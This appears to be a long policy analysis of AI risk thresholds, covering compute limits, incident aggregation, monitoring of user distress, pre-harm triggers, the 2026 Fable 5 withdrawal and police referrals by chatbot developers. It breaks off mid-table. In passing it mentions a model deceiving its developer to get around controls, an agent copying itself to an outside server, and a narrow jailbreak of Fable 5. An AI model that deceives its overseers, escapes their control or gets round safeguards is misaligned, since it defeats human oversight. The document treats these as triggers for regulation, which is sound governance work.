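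Revenue is an awkward measure for deciding which companies face stricter rules. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors and spent it all on training would have almost no revenue, so it would escape SB 53's stricter tier while building one of the most capable models in the world. A threshold based on spending on AI development would cover it. Any threshold based on a company's size, however, leaves out the small firm that turns a freely available model into something dangerous. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

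Size thresholds of either kind only determine who is covered. OpenAI exceeded all of California's thresholds, but KQED reports that it still had no duty to tell the state about the break-in.

### How a fixed limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls *k*-fold each year. A model that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*k*ᵗ in *t* years. It will need a tenth of *C* when *k*ᵗ = 10, which happens after

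*t* = ln 10 / ln *k* years.

If *k* is 3, that is 2.1 years. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is the first that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Both laws cover it. After about eight months, another company could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, just within California's limit. The EU's limit is ten times lower, so its law would continue to cover such models for another 2.1 years.

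*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which makes *k* about 2.8. Under their range of 5 to 14 months, a tenfold gap closes in 1.4 to 3.9 years. The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so it may understate the current pace.

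The computation used to train leading systems has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so more and more models cross any fixed limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and only two above California's limit of 10²⁶. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the EU's limit (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above California's (45 to 148).

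These two trends require opposite changes to the limit. After two years, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ to keep covering only the leading models, but fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ (with *k* at 3) to keep covering every model with the abilities that originally required 10²⁵ operations. No single limit can do both, so a legislature has to choose between these aims.

Both laws tend to track the most advanced models. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them, and California's yearly review is meant to keep its definition of a frontier model up to date as they advance. This makes sense for finding new dangers, which usually appear in leading models first, but less sense for known ones, since instructions for making a pathogen are no less dangerous when newer models can also give them.

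A threshold based on measured ability would stay useful for longer than one based on computation. One of the studies in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on several standard tests, in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, into a single measure. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, sets the weight of each test, and the authority picks a reference model whose score serves as the limit. If the reference model stays the same, a model whose abilities exceed the limit is still covered even if it needed less computation to reach them. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and a high score in mathematics shows general ability, not that the model is dangerous. The authority could keep computation as the early filter and use tests like these to decide which models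 remain subject to the heavier duties.

Authorities have been slow to revise the thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to change its threshold when technology makes this necessary, which it can do without a full legislative procedure. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The version of the Act in force on 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. Changing California's threshold would be harder still. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but under the final version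 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

The main advantage of a size limit is that a developer planning next year's training run can know which rules will apply, and frequent changes to the limit would undermine this. The regular review periods that Erben and colleagues propose seem a fair compromise, especially if each new limit applied only to training that starts some months later.

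### Adding up related incidents

Many thresholds for responding to a covered company's failures apply to one incident at a time. SB 53's limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, for example, apply only to harm "arising from a single incident". Sixty attacks that each killed one person would not count, even if the same model had helped with all of them.

Aggregation means assessing related incidents together when each alone is too small to count. Grok's images of digitally undressed people are a clear example. Gomez and colleagues, citing the research group AI Forensics, give a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, Grok would produce a million in just over six days. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* puts the total in the millions. On Gomez and colleagues' severity scale, a single image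 might score 2 or 3 and the whole pattern 4 or 5.

An assessor needs a rule for which incidents to group together, because otherwise everything could be counted as one incident as broad as "AI gave bad advice". Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period. They allow three kinds of root cause, illustrated here with invented examples. A technical cause might be a broken filter that lets through every request in Portuguese. A capability cause might be the ability to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. A contextual cause might be a trend on one platform of posting such images under people's photographs.

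Whether a threshold is met can depend on the period over which cases are counted. Suppose a faulty recipe feature makes ten people ill each week and the threshold is 100 cases. If the developer counts cases over four weeks, it finds 40 and does nothing. If it counts over twelve weeks, it finds 120 and has to act. A short period suits faults that spread quickly, but a longer one is better for faults that cause a few cases at a time.

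Norcross's worry about adding up headaches matters less here than it seems to, because X could repair Grok's filter once and prevent every later picture. The cost of the repair should therefore be compared with the harm of all the pictures it prevents. This comparison doesn't assume that any of the women suffered more because there were thousands of others. Adding up the harms is harder to justify when it increases the punishment of one user, who made one picture and did not cause the other 160,000.

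A single developer cannot detect some patterns on its own. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published disinformation so that AI models would pick it up in training. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its stories 33% of the time. At best, each company could have seen that its own chatbot was getting some facts wrong. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and that developers would not have uncovered them even by sharing all their data with each other.

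### Harm with no single incident

Aggregation still requires separate incidents to count, so it doesn't work for the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users (about 0.07% of the total) who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody can point to the day the problem started or to an event that would end it. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a continuing harm spread thinly over a large population. A standing condition differs from a hazard because people are already being hurt, which is true here if ChatGPT makes at least some of these users worse.

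The rules for European banks show why ordinary incident thresholds fail here. Under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms measure a computer failure in several ways, and Gomez and colleagues list the main limits:

| What the firm measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Countries affected | Two or more EU member states |
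| Cost | More than €100,000 |

These are good thresholds for a bank. A duty manager can check most of them during the failure, with data the bank already has. Using both a percentage and an absolute number works for firms of any size, since 10% of a small bank's customers may be only 500 people, while 100,000 people may be a tiny share of a large bank's customers. DORA also requires firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause.

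Similar limits would work well for a sudden AI failure. Suppose a regulator required a response when a failure exceeded any two of them, and an update made a chatbot give wrong medicine doses to 150,000 people in one country for 30 hours. The failure would exceed the limits on clients and duration, so the developer would have to act before anyone had worked out the cost or counted the patients harmed.

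Half a million distressed users would meet the same test's thresholds for clients and duration every week of the year, and presumably its threshold for countries too. The alerts would be constant, so people would learn to ignore them. If the regulator exempted users' distress for that reason, nobody would be monitoring one of the largest possible harms from chatbots.

### Monitoring by tolerance

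Banks face the same difficulty because some fraud always occurs. They compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Based on their stress test, Gomez and colleagues propose this approach for AI. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, which could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed level.

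A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million monthly users. Its developer's classifier normally flags 7 in every 10,000 of them, or 7,000 people, for signs of psychosis or mania. An increase of more than 20%, to above 8.4 in 10,000, requires an investigation.

| Month | Users flagged | Per 10,000 | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,100 | 7.1 | Yes |
| February | 6,900 | 6.9 | Yes |
| March | 7,400 | 7.4 | Yes |
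| April | 9,100 | 9.1 | No |

April's count is 2,100 people above the baseline. If cases arise independently, a count that averages 7,000 typically varies by about 84 (its square root) in either direction, so chance does not explain the jump. The same tolerance would cause frequent false alarms at a service with 20,000 users, where the baseline would be 14 people. A count of 17 would breach the tolerance, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high in about one month in four. A small service therefore needs a wider tolerance or a longer counting period.

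The developer should first check whether a change to the classifier caused the rise, by running the old classifier on April's conversations. If an update raised the share of true cases that the classifier catches from 60% to 80%, the flagged rate would go from 7 to 9.3 even if no one's health had changed. Suppose the rise remains with the old classifier, and the developer had given a new version of the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users on 1 April. If the rate is 7.1 among users with the old version and 11.1 among those with the new one, the new version is almost certainly responsible. The developer can withdraw it without knowing which individuals it made ill, the question that the "but for" test could not answer.

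An overall rate can hide a change in who is affected. If children are a tenth of users and their rate doubles from 7 to 14 while everyone else's stays at 7, the overall rate rises only to 7.7 and triggers no intervention. Developers therefore need separate rates for the groups they most want to protect. They also need a fixed baseline. A rate that climbs 2% a month never looks abnormal compared with the previous month, but after a year it is 27% higher. Measured against a fixed baseline with a 20% tolerance, it would cross the threshold in the tenth month.

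A more serious weakness is that a bad rate can be steady. If a chatbot has been making thousands of people worse every month since its release, the baseline includes them and no alarm goes off. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance when a disruption becomes intolerable, which limits the level of harm as well as changes in it. A chatbot needs a similar limit, but setting one is hard without knowing how many of the 7 in 10,000 would have been ill anyway. Finding out takes research, such as randomised comparisons of different versions. Until someone does this research, a change in the rate is the better trigger because an engineer can act on it now.

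### Who sets the baseline

No AI framework yet uses monitoring of this kind, partly because there are no agreed categories. Without them, nobody can compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's. Even OpenAI's 0.07% has been described in two ways, since Gomez and colleagues say it also includes people with suicidal thoughts. Banks had the same problem and could not monitor their operational losses properly until the international Basel II rules gave them standard types of event to report.

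Shared data are also lacking. Developers, who hold the data and have the least reason to report bad news, publish occasional studies rather than monthly figures. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, the rate of potentially disempowering conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, which is the kind of change regular figures could reveal. If other developers had published comparable figures, people could tell whether the rise was specific to Claude or part of a wider change in how people use chatbots.

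Without outside rules, developers also choose their own baselines. Suppose the developer in the example had started counting only after a bad update, when the rate was already 10 in 10,000. With a tolerance of 20%, the limit would be 12, and April's 9.1 would look like an improvement. This can happen without dishonesty if a company starts measuring late.

Bill C-34 would provide some of the missing information. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), operators of regulated chatbots would have to publish safety plans that include the volume and type of user reports and an inventory of the data behind each plan. The new regulator could order them to give accredited researchers access to those data. User reports are a weak substitute for a measured rate, since people with delusions seldom report a chatbot that agrees with them. But researchers with access could run one classifier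 on several companies' conversations and calculate each baseline in the same way. The baselines would be useful only if companies kept data from before each major update, because a baseline calculated from later data would include the update's effects.

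## Acting before harm has occurred

If someone steals a model, its developer cannot wait to find out whether the model will help someone release a pathogen. By the time hospitals confirm the harm, the disease will be spreading and nobody will be able to take the model back. By contrast, a developer can wait a month to find out whether more of its users are falling ill.

A developer may never learn what harm an incident caused. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that whoever first notices a theft of model weights is unlikely to see the harm that follows. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the weights fill two terabytes and the thief's connection carries one gigabit a second, copying them takes about four and a half hours. A rule that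 allows intervention when the transfer is detected leaves some of that time to stop it, but waiting for a confirmed injury would leave none.

Current laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in California's SB 53 that does not require harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Intervening before harm is confirmed requires a different trigger, which could be an event that is alarming in itself, a near miss, a test result or an estimate of risk.

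### Events that always count

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. Smallpox suits this rule well because a laboratory can confirm a case, and because the disease no longer occurs naturally, so even one case means that something has gone badly wrong.

Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list of pre-harm triggers for AI, meaning events that call for a response whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. It has three entries: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They argue that an event belongs on the list when:

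- there is little time in which to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single party can see both the risk developing and the harm that results.

The short time and the likely harm are reasons to act at once. The developer's inability to see the whole chain of events is more a reason to tell someone else, because a developer that could see it all might be able to deal with the problem alone.

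Stolen weights clearly meet the conditions on time and visibility. Whether severe harm is likely is less clear, since the thief may be a rival company that wants a good model without paying to develop one. But even a 5% chance that the thief was planning a biological attack would justify an emergency response, so requiring harm to be "likely" seems too strict. A better test would be whether the chance is high enough given how bad the harm would be. A legislature can make that judgement once, when it writes the list, so that the duty engineer only has to check whether a listed event has occurred.

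That check is easiest for theft, because the normal number of thefts is zero and network logs can reveal a large transfer. It is harder for weapons assistance, because students, doctors and novelists ask about poisons every day, and someone has to judge whether an answer gave real help. "Loss of control" could mean anything from an agent ignoring one instruction to an agent copying itself to an outside server. A developer could make the term checkable by naming a specific event, such as an agent running on a computer that the developer cannot shut down.

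Gomez and colleagues ask about causation first, so they never checked the alleged ricin plot against their list of pre-harm triggers, although the plot involved the kind of weapon the list is meant to cover. For events this serious, it would be safer to raise the alarm before establishing AI's role.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose an agent sends a command to delete a hospital's appointment records and a permission check happens to stop it. The hospital loses nothing, but another hospital may use the same agent without that check.

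Aviation has long collected reports of near misses. Gomez and colleagues note that the international rules for accident investigation require no-blame inquiries into them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The arrangement benefits the regulator, which gives up some fines but learns about mistakes that nobody would otherwise have admitted.

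Tracking near misses also reveals changes sooner. Suppose a type of agent causes two serious deletions and 200 near misses a year, and an update doubles both rates. Four deletions in a year would be weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven. A rise from 200 near misses to 400 would almost certainly not be due to chance. But it could come from better reporting, so a regulator that treats every rise as bad news will soon discourage people from reporting.

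Gomez and Machado propose that a near miss should lead to an alert, which shares information, if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries also face. This limit is sensible because agents constantly make small errors, and there is nothing to learn from most of them. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI is developing a framework for reporting significant cases in which its models act against human intent. Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes would need some adapting here. It makes sense to protect an engineer who admits to leaving a test environment open, but not a company that reports the same fault five times without repairing it. That company has not made an honest mistake, and immunity would remove its reason to repair the fault.

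### Estimating the risk

Some dangers have produced neither accidents nor near misses. A regulator could set a risk threshold for these, which compares the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity with a level that society is prepared to accept. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, the expected loss is

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year.

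Suppose the regulator accepts up to 0.5 expected deaths a year from any one model. This model passes, but the verdict depends on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Chance of the disaster each year | Expected deaths a year | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | No |

The assessor could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They might have reasoned that ten people a year seriously want to cause an epidemic, that 1% of them would get past the model's safeguards, that 10% of those would make a pathogen, and that 1% of the pathogens would kill 1,000 people. Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. If each estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.8, the true chance is more than ten times higher.

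Experience will not correct the estimated chance of a disaster in time. Even if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99% chance of going ten years without one, so such a decade is almost no evidence that the lower estimate was right. A limit on each model's expected loss also does not limit the total. Twenty models with an expected loss of 0.1 deaths a year each would all meet the limit, but their combined expected loss would be two deaths a year.

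Writing out the chain is still useful because it shows which assumption matters most and how much a safeguard reduces the risk. If better filters halve the share of attackers who get through, they halve the risk, whatever the other figures are. The method is much better for comparing two safeguards than for deciding whether a model is safe.

### What a model can do

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, that triggers certain safeguards if a model has it. A developer can test for the ability before release, for example by asking biology students to attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, half of them with the model's help, and comparing the results. If the model adds nothing to what an attacker could already do, the risk from that route is close to zero,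 and the developer doesn't need to estimate how many attackers there are.

The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 set similar thresholds for weapons:

| Framework | Threshold | What crossing it required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release; at a further "Critical" level, during development as well |
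| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, such weapons | Stronger protection of the weights against theft, and safeguards against misuse |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The model helps people with limited resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A review, before general release, showing that the remaining risk is acceptable |

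All three also set thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Someone still has to turn criteria such as "meaningful" and "significantly" into a number. Suppose 4 of 20 students succeed without the model and 9 of 20 succeed with it. The model seems to have more than doubled the success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favour about one time in eleven. A scientist might reasonably call that result inconclusive, but a developer deciding whether to guard against a biological attack should treat the threshold as crossed and run a larger test.

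Measuring capability also leaves out much of what determines the risk, including a model's safeguards and who can use it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic gave a small number of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of its Fable 5 model without the strict biological and cybersecurity safeguards. The two models have much the same abilities, but releasing Mythos 5 to everyone would be far more dangerous than releasing Fable 5. A capability threshold can show that safeguards are necessary, but showing that they are good enough requires tests in which people try to break them.

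No one outside OpenAI has to agree that the company has met its own threshold. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires, but acknowledges that the leading developers largely set their own rules.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a danger before anyone had shown harm. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to see advanced models before release. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days' access instead of 30, and that some people feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

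On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

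The reported cause was a warning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic tested other models and reported that at least eight, including two from OpenAI, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter to block the behaviour.

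The government has not published the criterion it applied. It may have used a capability threshold based on the ability to find software flaws, but if other models on sale could do the same, the threshold should have applied to them too. The news site ActuIA warned that such a threshold could soon cover every leading model, but that waiting for an unreasonably high level of proof would mean acting too late.

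The criterion may instead have been any failure of a safeguard, a standard no developer could meet for long. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust against jailbreaks.

A risk threshold would fit the facts better. A small hole in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones, and the government could have wanted time to check for them. Eighteen days is not long for that. But this kind of judgement should depend on how much risk selling the model adds. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, the withdrawal prevented little, and it took a tool away from people repairing their own software. Anthropic's evidence on this point comes from its own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result. The government may also have known something it did not disclose.

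Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a political motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared the model for general release in July. Companies now had good reason to treat government requests as orders, whatever the motive in June.

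The explanation for lifting the controls was ambiguous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. "Alignment" could refer to the new filter or to almost anything else.

The administration reportedly completed its framework for advanced models in August but did not release it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October it was still unclear even which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on what he calls a de facto licensing system. Developers cannot prepare for a threshold they have not seen, and a court would struggle to judge whether the government had applied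 it fairly.

A better criterion would be based on what the jailbreak makes possible that other available models do not, whether it works for many kinds of request, and how quickly the developer can block it. Anthropic says it is building a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies should not be the final judges of their own failures, but a published scale would give the government a standard to cite.

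### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic objected only to how the government used its power. Two days before the controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block dangerous releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder notes that he based the proposal on aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers.

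Amodei's next proposals covered training as well as release. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the law would also let the government block training or releases, and would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

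The argument for intervening as early as training is that a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and that someone can steal it as soon as it exists.

The waiting period has a practical advantage over risk and capability thresholds: it is triggered by a date, so nobody has to estimate a probability. Its effect depends on how often companies produce new models. If a new model appears every four months and the wait delays the next one in full, 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by 50% to 75%. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days, which would lengthen the same cycle by about 12%. Anthropic's rule applies to any model that "advances the frontier", so somebody still has to decide which models do.

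David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

He is right about fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $40 billion in revenue and half from one with $40 million. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers, and Lehane, writing for OpenAI, wants requirements that apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. But an exemption doesn't fully answer his objection, because a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.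 VandeHei and Allen mention the opposite worry, that small models which anyone can download and alter may have few safeguards left.

Anthropic's stake in the proposal is a good reason for someone else to write the details, but it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's behaviour, and Amodei says that no incident prompted this. Such a delay gives up part of the company's lead, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to burden its rivals.

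### How much precaution

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, a bill planned by the American congressman Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

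The best argument for precaution is that a government can soon reverse a decision to block a safe model, but nobody can undo an epidemic that a dangerous model could help cause. Developers also have more reason to produce evidence of safety if they cannot sell the model without it.

Opponents reply that delay also does irreversible harm. Suppose a new model would help researchers save 10,000 lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about 1,150 deaths that the model could have helped prevent. If the delay made a disaster one percentage point less likely, the disaster would have to kill more than about 115,000 people for the delay to save lives on balance. Amodei takes this harm seriously, and has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Precaution can also weaken defences, since the same model that finds flaws for an attacker can find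 them for the people who repair them.

Both supporters and opponents of delaying a model's release have to estimate small probabilities. If they think a delay cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point rather than a full point, the disaster would have to be ten times as deadly to justify the delay. A vague fear is a poor reason to block a model, because an equally vague hope would be enough to justify releasing it. Precaution is easier to defend when it responds to something specific, such as stolen weights or a failed safeguard test, and when it is easy to reverse.

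An emergency block could also end automatically unless the agency justified it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Suppose a block expired after 30 days unless the agency published its test results. The government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June on the same thin evidence, but it would have had to publish its results by 12 July or let the model return.

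## When a developer should report a user to the police

Deciding when to report a user to the police is the hardest threshold that developers now apply by themselves. They have to predict what a stranger will do, usually from text alone, and most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone. A developer that reports a harmless user cannot take the report back, whereas a government that blocks a safe model can release it a month later. A developer that doesn't report a dangerous user may learn of its mistake only after the user has hurt someone.

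### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company gets from a conversation to a police report:

1. Automated detection. Classifiers and other software scan what users write and how they behave for signs that they are breaking the rules.
2. Human review. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.
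3. Ban or dismissal. The reviewer dismisses the flag, sends it for closer review or finds a violation that warrants a ban. The user can appeal against a ban.
4. Deeper assessment. In a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, investigators rate the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. Referral. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

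The last step follows Mill's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others. When users seem likely to hurt only themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines, professionals or people they trust.

Deciding whether to refer a user to the police requires predicting what the user will do next, whereas a ban depends mostly on what the user has already written, which a reviewer can compare with a policy. OpenAI's post does not define "credible" or "imminent", or list the structured criteria. "Credible" presumably means that the user seems serious and able to act, and "imminent" that the violence could happen soon.

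### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after a human review. Staff disagreed about whether to tell the police, and OpenAI did not. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account (O'Leary, 2026). A Californian lawsuit alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). If that is true, the software and some staff detected the danger, and the failure lay in the threshold for referral or in how someone applied it.

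The ban also did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed. A developer that bans a dangerous user without telling the police can therefore end up knowing less about that person than it did before.

OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to state a target, means and timing before the company will treat a risk as imminent and credible. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

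That statement is less reassuring because O'Leary made it knowing what the account's owner had done. A better test would be to apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and count how many other people OpenAI would have reported. O'Leary also says the work with experts on the criteria began "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have had some of the new criteria before the shooting. If it did, rechecking earlier bans against them could have led it to report this account to the police in time.

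About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and few people would call an attack eight months away "imminent". If OpenAI would nevertheless refer the account now, the word no longer describes its practice very well. It would be clearer for a developer to tell the police about any credible threat, and to use imminence only to choose how. The developer would make an emergency call if the attack could happen tonight, and otherwise send a written report that specialists can assess over the following days.

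### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many concerned threats to specific people or led to arrests. The company also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria doubled the number of referrals or barely changed it.

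OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates. Its *Trust & transparency* page already lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Because the authorities approached OpenAI in those cases, the figure does not show how well the company chooses whom to report.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer who they alleged had talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

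The outcome does not show whether this referral saved a child's life or put a man in jail for thoughts he would never have acted on, because in both cases nobody has attacked the boy. Counting arrests would not settle the question, since police can arrest someone who was never going to do anything.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This complaint is fair whatever the man intended, because a violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just suggested a story about a murder than if the user typed it unprompted. A developer should send the police both sides of the conversation.

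Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

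If she thought nobody would read what she wrote, she may not have meant to frighten anyone, as people usually assume when they call something a threat. The police still had a good reason to find out whether she had a gun and meant to use it. Anthropic could decide whether to report her, but it could not control whether the report would lead to a conversation on her doorstep or a criminal charge. A developer therefore has to consider the harsher outcome when it sets its threshold for reporting.

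Developers may also judge threats to themselves differently from threats to others. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats*, published by Focal News, a small local site in San Francisco, reports that Anthropic made at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and the company handed over users' identities even when its own security staff doubted that a threat was credible. Any business may report threats against its employees, but most cannot read the private writing of the person they are reporting. A company that can is a poor judge of whether to report threats against itself.

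### Why most referrals may be wrong

Even excellent detection produces many false alarms when what it looks for is very rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 800 million users and 200 of them will attempt serious violence in the next year. The developer's software flags 90% of those 200, or 180 people, but it also wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or about 80,000 people. Only about one in 445 flagged users is dangerous.

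Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they keep 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, they refer 171 dangerous users and 800 harmless ones, so only about one in six of the users they refer is dangerous.

The reviewers could be stricter or more lenient:

| Flags that reviewers keep | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Referrals that are right | Dangerous users missed |
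|---|---|---|---|---|
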